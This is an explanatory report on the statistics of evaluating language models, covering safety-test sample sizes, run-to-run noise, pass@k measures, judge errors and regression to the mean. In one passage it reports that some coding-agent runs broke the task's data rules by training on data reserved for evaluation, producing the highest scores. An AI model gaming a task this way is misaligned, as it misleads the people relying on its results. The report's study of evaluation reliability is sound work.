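| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
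| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides much less independent information. The correction matters for conclusions about other passages or problems, but not for the score on these questions.

Grouping can also matter when two models answer the same questions, because one of them may be better at a whole subject. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as groups, the number of neighbouring pairs of models that the benchmark could not separate rose from four to six out of nine. The clustered standard error is also unreliable on small sets of questions. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave accurate intervals at every sample size.

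Several answers to one prompt also form a group. Kaur discusses a safety test in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. The test used 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each. The card reports harmful responses to four of the prompts, a rate of 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. But users receive individual responses, and the published figures are not enough to calculate what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.

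### What a clean test shows about rare behaviours

Some failures matter even if they happen once in thousands of answers, for example when a model gives instructions for a weapon or an agent deletes a customer's data. A test of moderate size will often find none. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this probability is 5%:

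(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting more than 30 operations without a single death or complication. By the same rule, 300 answers with no harmful ones are compatible with a harmful-answer rate of 1 in 100.

Kaur applied this reasoning to safety benchmarks. The table gives, for several true rates, the probability that a test finds nothing. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100.

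| True rate of harmful answers | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | below 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A model that fails once in 1,000 answers is more likely than not to pass all 520 prompts. At 20 million requests a week, it would fail 20,000 times.

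Kaur also defends clean results against critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether. A clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps distinguish those two.

A Bayesian analysis can replace the upper limit with a best estimate, but when no failures have occurred, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. After 300 trials without a failure, a uniform prior gives an average failure rate of 0.33%, while another common default, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.17%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that because these supposedly neutral priors give different answers, analysts should use a prior that reflects what they already know. If a provider has logged about one failure per 10,000 answers from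 earlier versions of a model, 300 trials of the new version without a failure should hardly change the estimate.

Comparing two versions is harder still. Detecting that a harmful rate has halved from 1% to 0.5%, with 80% power, takes about 4,670 prompts per version. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the power is only 23%, even in a one-sided test for improvement. Detecting a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 prompts per version. Small tests can mislead in both directions. If the rate rises fivefold from 0.1% to 0.5%, a second test of 300 prompts still produces no harmful answers 22% of the time. If the rate stays at 0.1%, the second test produces at least one harmful answer 26% of the time. One such answer proves that the model can produce it but is poor evidence that the model has become more dangerous.

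Testers need fewer prompts if they choose ones that provoke the behaviour more often. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes only about 200 prompts per version. But testers must then assume that the rate in ordinary use rises and falls with the rate on these prompts. Kaur found that the prompts in two safety benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries, so testers need separate evidence for this assumption.

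Testers can also estimate the rare rate without waiting for the event to happen by chance. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some prompts, harmful answers appear only after 10,000 or more samples. The paper reduces the number of samples needed by combining model steering, which pushes a model towards certain outputs, with established methods for estimating the probability of rare events. Steering generally requires access to the model's internals, which providers have but API customers usually do not.

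## Why does one run per task mislead?

More items make a score more precise, but a system that passes an item today may fail the same item tomorrow. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on office work in a web browser and reset the applications to the same state before every attempt. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 out of 1 in three attempts at processing an expense claim across three business applications. On another task, about a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6's three scores ranged from 0 to 0.68. A user who saw Qwen's first attempt before an update and its third attempt afterwards would conclude that the model had become much worse.

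### Where run-to-run noise comes from

Two answers to the same prompt can differ because tokens are drawn at random. Rounding errors can also make them differ, even at temperature zero, by changing which token is most likely.

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, has no value between 1 and about 1.0078. If a program adds 0.0016 and 0.0027, then adds 1, the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each sum rounds back down to 1.

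Such errors matter when two tokens are almost tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. They tested four open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (how many requests the server handles together). Across the 12 combinations, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, and 1.0 point on a set of 500 problems. Both standard deviations fell almost to zero when the researchers used 32-bit numbers.

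API customers cannot hold these conditions fixed. Willison (2025) quotes the main finding of Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*: answers at temperature zero vary mainly because server load, and therefore batch size, varies. Providers can make the arithmetic independent of batch size, but this slows the model. The slowdown was 61.5% with Thinking Machines Lab's method and averaged 34% with the version in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

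One run per item would not be enough even if a system's answers were fully repeatable. If such a system answers differently, something has changed, but it may only be a harmless difference in rounding. That difference can change which of several nearly tied tokens the model picks, so some items will newly pass and others newly fail even if the system is no better or worse overall.

The performance of agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, also depends on the computing environment. A program may run out of memory, or a website may respond slowly. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six different limits on computing resources. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail when the benchmark's recommended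 limits were strictly enforced, compared with 0.5% without limits. The pass rate was six percentage points higher without limits.

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes on tasks the model would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the extra capacity let the model succeed with methods that need more resources, such as installing large software packages. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

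Spreading runs over several days averages out the effects of conditions that vary from day to day, but not the effect of a fixed memory limit, which affects every run in the same way. Anthropic noticed that pass rates fluctuated with the time of day, probably because its API responds more slowly in heavy traffic, but did not measure the effect. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to choose resource limits that should not affect scores in version 4.0.

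### Temperature zero and long tasks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much the scores of coding agents vary when nothing has changed. They tested six agents, pairing each of three open models with each of two harnesses, on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from real software projects and checks the solutions with automatic tests. Each agent attempted every task ten times at its recommended temperature and ten times at temperature zero, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The table gives the average pass rate over ten runs through the whole set and the standard deviation between runs.

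| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

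The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. At temperature zero, the standard deviation was no lower for any of the six agents and was higher for four. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter, though, so these increases may be due to chance. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's pass rate by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other, so testing this model at zero doesn't measure the performance users get at 1.0.

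In a long task, a small early difference can grow over many steps. Between two runs of DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the first difference typically came at the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and at the 56th at temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero on a task from the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, inserted its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

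Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in office work, where an agent that spends 50 steps on a failed approach may have too few left to finish. They also calculate that an agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 12 independent checkpoints completes the whole task only 54% of the time, so a single run is almost as likely to fail as to succeed.

### Splitting the variance

Let pᵢ be the probability that the system passes item i. If the tester runs the item k times, the share of passes has mean pᵢ and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/k. The probabilities also differ between items, with variance Var(pᵢ). By the law of total variance, these two variances add up to the variance of the result on a randomly chosen item. Averaging over n independent items divides the sum by n:

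Var(score) = Var(pᵢ)/n + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(nk)

E is the average over all items, and the formula assumes that the judge always gives the same answer the same verdict. The first term is the noise from item sampling, and the second is run-to-run noise. With one run per item, they add up to p(1 − p)/n, where p is the average pass rate. This is the square of the ordinary standard error, so the standard error already includes both kinds of noise but does not show how much each contributes.

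The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for three tests that each have 100 items and an average pass rate of 60%.

| Items in the test | 1 run each | 5 runs each | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass 60% of the time | 4.9 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 40 always pass, 40 pass half the time, 20 never pass | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 60 always pass, 40 never pass | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Repeated runs reduce only the second term, so they help when many items pass on some runs and fail on others. A tester who treated the 500 answers from five runs as independent would calculate a standard error of 2.2 points for all three tests, which is correct only for the first.

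When a tester uses the same items before and after a possible change, the difficulty of the items cancels out. An item that was hard before is usually still hard, and subtracting the two results removes what they have in common. If dᵢ is the true change in the pass probability of item i, then:

Var(difference) = Var(dᵢ)/n + (E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] before + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] after)/(nk)

If the system has not changed, every dᵢ is zero and only run-to-run noise remains. For the mixed test in the middle row, the standard error of the difference is 6.9 points with two different sets of items and one run per item, 4.5 with the same items and one run per item, and 2.0 with the same items and five runs per item.

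The split also explains why Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Var(pᵢ) is then 1/12, and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every pᵢ becomes 0 or 1. The run-to-run noise disappears, but Var(pᵢ) rises to 1/4. The total for a single run is still 1/4, but repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

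*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found this pattern in real comparisons of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Run-to-run variation was the main source of noise at a temperature of 0.8 and item sampling was the main source at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same.

### How large is run-to-run noise in practice?

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both parts for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. For the median model, even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%. The runs used a temperature of 0.3, and the paper notes that repeated runs may help more at higher temperatures.

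Wang, however, concludes that averaging over repeated runs can greatly increase a test's power. The two findings are compatible because they answer different questions. Zhou and colleagues asked how precisely one model's score predicts its performance on new problems, and most of that uncertainty comes from differences between problems. Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, which cancels most of those differences, so run-to-run noise usually makes up most of the remaining variation.

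Wang illustrates this with the programming test HumanEval. For two models that score around 50%, a difference must reach about 11 points to be significant if each model answers a different set of questions once, and about 8 if both answer the same questions once. If both answer the same questions many times, 2 to 4 points are enough.

A before-and-after test on fixed items makes the same kind of comparison as Wang's. Measurements by Zhou and colleagues support the same conclusion. For their median model, about three quarters of the variance of a single-run score came from differences between problems. All of that variance would cancel if someone tested an unchanged model twice on the same problems and compared the scores.

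Run-to-run noise was a larger share of the total for some of the coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the ordinary standard error with 500 items is 2.1 points. The standard deviation between runs on the same items was 1.5 points, so run-to-run noise made up about half of the variance. The median standard deviation across all configurations was also 1.5 points. At that level, two runs of an unchanged agent will differ by at least two points 35% of the time and by at least three points 16% of the time.

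Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs through the whole set each version needs for 80% power:

runs per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation between runs)² / (change to detect)²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point change takes about 9 runs per version, or 9,000 attempts in total. Detecting a 1-point change takes 36 runs per version, and would take 8 for the least noisy configuration and 51 for the noisiest. These figures apply to the benchmark's 500 tasks. Whether a change carries over to other programming tasks also depends on how much it varies from task to task, and more runs do not reduce that uncertainty.

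Someone who cares about a single task cannot average over other items. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. They scored the finished programs on a million flights the agents had not seen, using AUC, the probability that a program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They tested three agents, each with two models, and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

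Among the runs that followed the task's rules, the average scores of the six pairings spanned 0.0095, less than the median pairing's standard deviation between its own runs, which was 0.0107. If a team compared two agents on the same model with three runs each, the agent with the lower average would come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Distinguishing them reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Scoring added little to this variation, since retraining and rescoring the same finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002. Unannounced changes to the hosted services that ran the models may also have contributed.

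Single runs can also hide a real improvement. When the researchers replaced one of the models with a larger one from the same family, the average score rose by 0.0091, about seven standard errors. But if they had compared one run of each, the smaller model would have scored higher 28% of the time. An outstanding result from a single run is also unreliable evidence, because the run may have broken the task's data rules. Ten of the 312 runs did, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, and they included the seven highest scores.

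Some tests are much more stable. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) tested ten models five times each on tasks involving particle physics software. On the 28 main tasks, 82.5% of pass-or-fail outcomes were the same in all five runs, and the average score had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. *Jais 3* (2026) reports three runs per model on each benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The least stable benchmark, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, had only 100 questions.

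Testers can measure a test's noise by repeating it a few times and checking each item's results. If item i passes c of k runs, then c(k − c)/(k(k − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the average over all items gives the run-to-run noise. Wang shows that this works far better than comparing total scores. In an example with 100 items, five runs and a pass probability of 50%, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the item-by-item estimate.

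### Consistency: pass@k and pass^k

Two systems with the same average pass rate can differ greatly in consistency, which two measures can show. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For an item with pass probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its items. When k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary pass rate.

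In practice, testers estimate both from m attempts at each item, of which c succeed:

pass@k = 1 − (m − c choose k)/(m choose k)

pass^k = (c choose k)/(m choose k)

For an item that passes seven of ten attempts, these formulas give a pass@3 of 99% and a pass^3 of 29%.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be 0.5%. The agent therefore solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, with a substantial group in between. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass rate of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

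An update can reduce consistency without changing the average, as in this invented example with 100 items.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Items that always pass | 60 | 40 |
| Items that pass half the time | 20 | 60 |
| Items that never pass | 20 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 70% | 70% |
| pass@3 | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| pass^3 | 62.5% | 47.5% |

One run of each version would give about 70 passes, so the tester would see no change. But at least 20 items that always passed before now fail half the time. A user who relied on the system for those tasks would be right to complain, though another might be pleased that tasks which had never worked now sometimes do. Running each version twice would be enough to reveal the difference, because the two runs would disagree on about 10 items before the update and about 30 after it.

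Which measure matters more depends on the use. A programmer who can test each result and try again benefits from a high pass@k, but pass@k is of little use to people who cannot tell which of the k answers is right. A company that lets an agent process payments unattended needs a high pass^k.

The number of attempts per task must be the same before and after. Someone who compared DeepSWE-preview's single-attempt pass rate in R2E-Gym with its pass@5 would see an 18.5-point improvement in an unchanged system.

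## How far can a single verdict on an answer be trusted?

A judge sometimes fails a good answer or passes a bad one. The calculations so far leave out these errors, which add to the variation in the answers.

### Random misgrading shrinks a real change

The effect on a pass rate follows from two probabilities, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out. Let θ be the true share of good answers, q₁ the probability that the judge passes a good answer, and q₀ the probability that the judge fails a bad one. Then:

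observed pass rate = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

If a judge wrongly fails 10% of good answers and wrongly passes 10% of bad ones, the observed pass rate is 0.8θ + 0.1, where θ is the true pass rate. When the true rate falls from 70% to 65%, the observed rate falls from 66% to 62%, so a five-point drop appears as four points. The standard error stays about the same. With 100 items, it is 4.7 points at an observed rate of 66%, compared with 4.6 for a perfect judge. Detecting this drop therefore takes about 2,260 items per version instead of 1,370, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

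A tester who knows q₀ and q₁ can solve the equation for θ, which turns the observed 62% back into 65%. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. It restores the size of the drop but also divides the standard error by 0.8, so the test is no better at detecting the change. The direction of the bias depends on the true rate. In an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), a judge wrongly passes 30% of bad answers and wrongly fails 10% of good ones, so a true rate of 40% appears as 54% and a true rate of 90% appears as 84%.

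### When the judge errs more on one version

Random misgrading makes real changes harder to see. A judge whose error rate differs between the two versions can make a change appear where there is none, hide a real one or reverse its apparent direction. In the table, the judge makes each kind of error 10% of the time on the old version's answers.

| True pass rate | Judge's errors on the new version | Observed pass rate | Apparent change |
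|---|---|---|---|
| 70% → 65% | The same as before | 66% → 62% | −4 points |
| 70% → 70% | Fails 20% of good answers | 66% → 59% | −7 points |
| 70% → 65% | Passes 20% of bad answers | 66% → 65.5% | −0.5 points |
| 70% → 75% | Fails 20% of good answers | 66% → 62.5% | −3.5 points |

More items make this problem worse. In the second row, where nothing has changed, a standard test shows a significant difference about 18% of the time with 100 items per version and about 90% of the time with 1,000.

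*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that a judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether its errors will distort a comparison between versions. Suppose 60 of 100 answers from each version are good. If the judge passes ten bad answers from the old version and fails ten good ones from the new, it is 90% accurate on both, yet the measured pass rate falls from 70% to 50%.

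Judges with similar accuracy can differ in how often their errors are lenient. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), model judges marked answers right or wrong with about 96% accuracy, but only 57% to 70% on ambiguous answers. With a basic grading prompt, 81% of their errors were lenient, compared with 52% for a prompt containing long examples, at almost the same accuracy. Switching from the basic prompt to the one with examples would by itself lower the pass rate by about two percentage points.

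Correcting both versions' scores with the same pair of error rates can make a false difference between them larger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses this risk. In the second row of the table, applying the old version's error rates to both would change the observed 66% and 59% to 70% and 61%, and the false decline would grow from seven points to almost nine.

### How often model judges reverse themselves

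If a judge makes independent random errors on 10% of answers and grades the same 100 answers twice, about 18 verdicts will differ. From these errors alone, the difference between the two pass rates has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured such reversals in four model judges, which compared the same pairs of answers ten times at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. The reversals were concentrated on close comparisons. On the items where Gemini's verdict changed at all, its flip rate was about 40%. The reversals largely averaged out over the whole benchmark. By Gemini's verdicts, none of the ten tested models switched between winning and losing against the baseline in any of the ten repetitions.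 Readers can therefore mostly ignore this noise in the overall score, but not in a single verdict on a doubtful answer.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that verdicts were less stable under harder conditions. Two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each, at a temperature of 1.0 and with the answers in random order. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the same judge's majority verdict, and the share exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions. Some of these reversals happened because the order of the answers changed. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations.

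Taking the majority of several verdicts per answer reduces this noise. If errors are independent and occur 10% of the time, a majority of three verdicts is wrong 2.8% of the time, and a majority of five is wrong 0.9% of the time. The five-point drop from the first example appears as 4.7 points with three verdicts, compared with four points with one. Ayyagari recommends at least five repetitions. Yagubyan's judges needed 11 verdicts on average before their majority had a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50.

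Repeating a judgment doesn't remove an error that the judge makes every time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 model judges. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it had the strongest preference for one position, which it chose about 69% of the time. If a tester always showed the old version's answer first, this judge would find a clear winner between two equally good versions.

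### Order and length

Swapping the order of two answers shows how many verdicts depend on that order. On JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct answers, Norman and colleagues found that the median judge changed 17% of its verdicts after the swap, and GPT-4o-mini changed 38%. Verdicts that change contain little information. For the four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the original verdict was correct on 60% to 69% of the pairs where it stayed the same after the swap, but on only 47% to 51% of the pairs where it changed, which is about chance.

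A tester can ask for a verdict on two answers in both orders and count a reversal as a tie, but in *Judging the Judges* (2026), a position-swap procedure lowered three judges' accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 points on deliberately misleading pairs. Randomising the order instead requires no extra verdicts and stops a preference for one position from consistently favouring one version.

Length matters because updates often change the length of answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* tested answers padded with filler and found that three judges preferred them (scores of +0.24 to +0.44), while Claude leaned towards the shorter answer (−0.12) and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). Padding tests the effect of length more directly, since length and quality vary together in ordinary pairs. An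 update that only made answers wordier could therefore be scored as an improvement by one judge and a decline by another.

### Human graders also disagree

Human graders also disagree with each other. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had three people independently score 54 pieces of work on each of three tasks. The rank correlation between two graders is 1 if they order the work identically and 0 if their orderings are unrelated. It averaged 0.39 for matching a target image, 0.28 for a job application message and 0.23 for humorous acronyms. Agreement was highest on the image task, where the graders had a definite target to compare the work with.

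GPT-5, the study's model judge, had an average correlation of 0.30 with the human scores, the same as the human graders had with one another. But GPT-5's figure is its correlation with the mean of three graders' scores, which is less noisy than one grader's scores. Its correlation with a single grader was probably nearer 0.22.

Yagubyan cites a 2021 study by Clark and colleagues in which human evaluators comparing generated texts were inconsistent on about 20% of pairs. If one person tests the old version and another tests the new one, their difference in taste becomes part of the apparent change.

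### What people expect to see

Beliefs about a model can also influence the verdict. On Hacker News, BoorishBears, a developer who runs a consumer product based on language models, described many times announcing a fix before it had reached the live product. Users still "immediately flooded in with praise" for the restored performance. This is an anecdote from an anonymous commenter, who didn't say how many users noticed nothing.

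In a controlled experiment, Morabito and colleagues gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models, after showing them a page that either described the model correctly or presented it as a better or worse one. Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but had not closed. The quality of people's work depended on the model they actually used, and the description had no significant effect on it. Changes in people's impressions were related to whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt, but not to how well they had done.

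The effect of a label does not always last. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people expected more from an input device described as using AI, but after using it they rated its usability no higher. Neither experiment tested the effect of telling people that a familiar model had just been updated, so the size of that effect is unknown.

People are also poor at noticing whether a model has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023), 252 people searched for matches to historical portraits using one of two face-recognition models, chosen at random for each search. After each search, they said whether the model was the same as in the previous search, and they were right 48.9% of the time. 57% reported a change when the model had changed, and 62% did when it had not. The repeated question may have encouraged suspicion. The portraits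 also usually differed between searches, but users who compare this week's answers with last week's usually have different tasks too.

Labels also influence model judges. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled one answer in each pair as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then swapped the labels. This shifted the choices of six older judges towards the "new" answer by 9 to 71 percentage points, and most of the judges never mentioned the date in their explanations.

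Earlier scores have a similar influence. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 20 fixed texts, with or without a note that the text was a revision and had previously received a failing score, which the researchers chose at random. The note lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate by 22 points and GPT-4.1's by 14, while two Llama models showed no clear change. In a follow-up numerical scoring test, telling the judge to disregard the note did not reduce the effect, so testers should remove old scores before regrading.

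### A blind review with a human baseline

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of 296 AI-written code changes for three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Most of the changes had already passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The reviewers were four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a software project. They also received 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and were not told who had written each change.

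The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. If METR had used their verdicts without adjustment, it would have counted this strictness against the AI models. Instead, it divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their pass rates on the automatic tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points.

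The division is the Rogan–Gladen correction with q₁ = 0.68 and q₀ = 1. It assumes that the human changes were all good, that maintainers never accept a bad change, and that they are as strict with good AI changes as with good human ones. If they also accepted 10% of bad changes, the model with 34% would have a corrected score of 41% instead of 50%. The 68% baseline is also uncertain. It comes from 47 changes, so its 95% Wilson interval runs from 54% to 80%, which would put the same model's corrected score between 43% and 63%. METR leaves this uncertainty out of its intervals, and it acknowledges that maintainers may have recognised some of the old human changes.

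### Grading old and new answers together

The same design works for an update if the tester saved the old version's answers. The tester runs the same items on the new version and removes version names, dates and earlier scores from both sets of answers. The judge then grades all the answers in one shuffled batch, several times each. If the judge has become harsher over time, as the Chatbot Arena voters did, the harsher standard applies to both versions. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) similarly has the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled answers, to detect changes in the judge during continuous monitoring.

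Removing the version names may not be enough to blind graders, because a new version often has a recognisable style. Testers can ask human graders to guess which version wrote each answer. More than about 60 correct guesses in 100 suggest that the blinding has failed.

Judging both versions' answers in the same batch also doesn't remove a judge's bias against the new version's style. To check for this bias, people need to label a random sample of answers from each version, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and compare the judge's error rates on the two samples. It takes about 200 good answers from each version to detect that a judge wrongly fails 20% of one version's good answers and 10% of the other's.

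## How does regression to the mean produce false declines and false recoveries?

Testers often choose what to retest based on its last score. An unusually high or low score is usually due partly to chance, and the same luck is unlikely to recur, so the next score tends to be closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Francis Galton described regression to the mean in the 1880s, when he found that tall parents had children who were shorter than themselves on average, and short parents had children who were taller. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman noticed the same effect while teaching flight instructors in the Israeli air force. One instructor told him that cadets flew worse after being praised for a good manoeuvre and better after being shouted at for a bad one. Kahneman realised that cadets tend to fly a more ordinary manoeuvre after an unusually good or bad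 one, whatever the instructor does.

### The formula and an example

Suppose that two measurements have the same average and spread, and that a straight line describes the relation between them. Then:

E[second | first] = mean + r(first − mean)

The left side is the expected second result for someone who knows the first one, and r is the correlation between repeated measurements. If r is 1, results repeat exactly and there is no regression. If r is 0, the first result says nothing about the second, and the best prediction is the mean. When nothing has changed between the measurements, r is the share of the variance that comes from real differences:

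r = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of noise)

Suppose the success probabilities of a test's items follow a Beta(2,2) distribution, a symmetrical hump between 0 and 1 with a mean of 50% and a variance of 0.05. A single pass-or-fail attempt at a random item has a total variance of 0.25, so the correlation between two attempts at the same item is r = 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. If the model failed an item, scoring 0, its expected score on a retest of that item is 0.5 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.5), or 40%. If it passed, the expected score is 60%.

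Of 100 items, about 50 fail and 50 pass. When the tester reruns all 100 on the unchanged system, about 20 of the failures pass and about 20 of the passes fail, so about 50 items still pass. Someone who retests only the failures sees the pass rate rise from 0% to about 40%, and someone who retests only the passes sees it fall from 100% to about 60%.

More runs in the first test weaken the effect. With k runs per item, r in this example is k/(k + 4). An item that fails all four of its runs is expected to pass 25% of later runs, and one that fails all ten is expected to pass 14%.

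Most real systems are more repeatable than this. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) had four small open models answer 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each, and measured how strongly single attempts at the same question correlate. The table shows the formula's results for two of these models and for the coding agent DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym. The agent's r of about 0.5 follows from the spread between the ten runs by Bjarnason and colleagues.

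| System | Pass rate | r for one attempt | Failed items that pass on a retest | Passed items that fail on a retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2,2) example | 50% | 0.20 | 40% | 40% |
| DeepSWE-preview, software tasks | 34% | 0.50 | 17% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 39% | 0.74 | 10% | 16% |
| Qwen3 8B, multiple choice | 48% | 0.96 | 2% | 2% |

On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview would therefore pass about 56 tasks it had failed in the previous run and fail about 56 it had passed.

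### Adopting a model after an impressive first week

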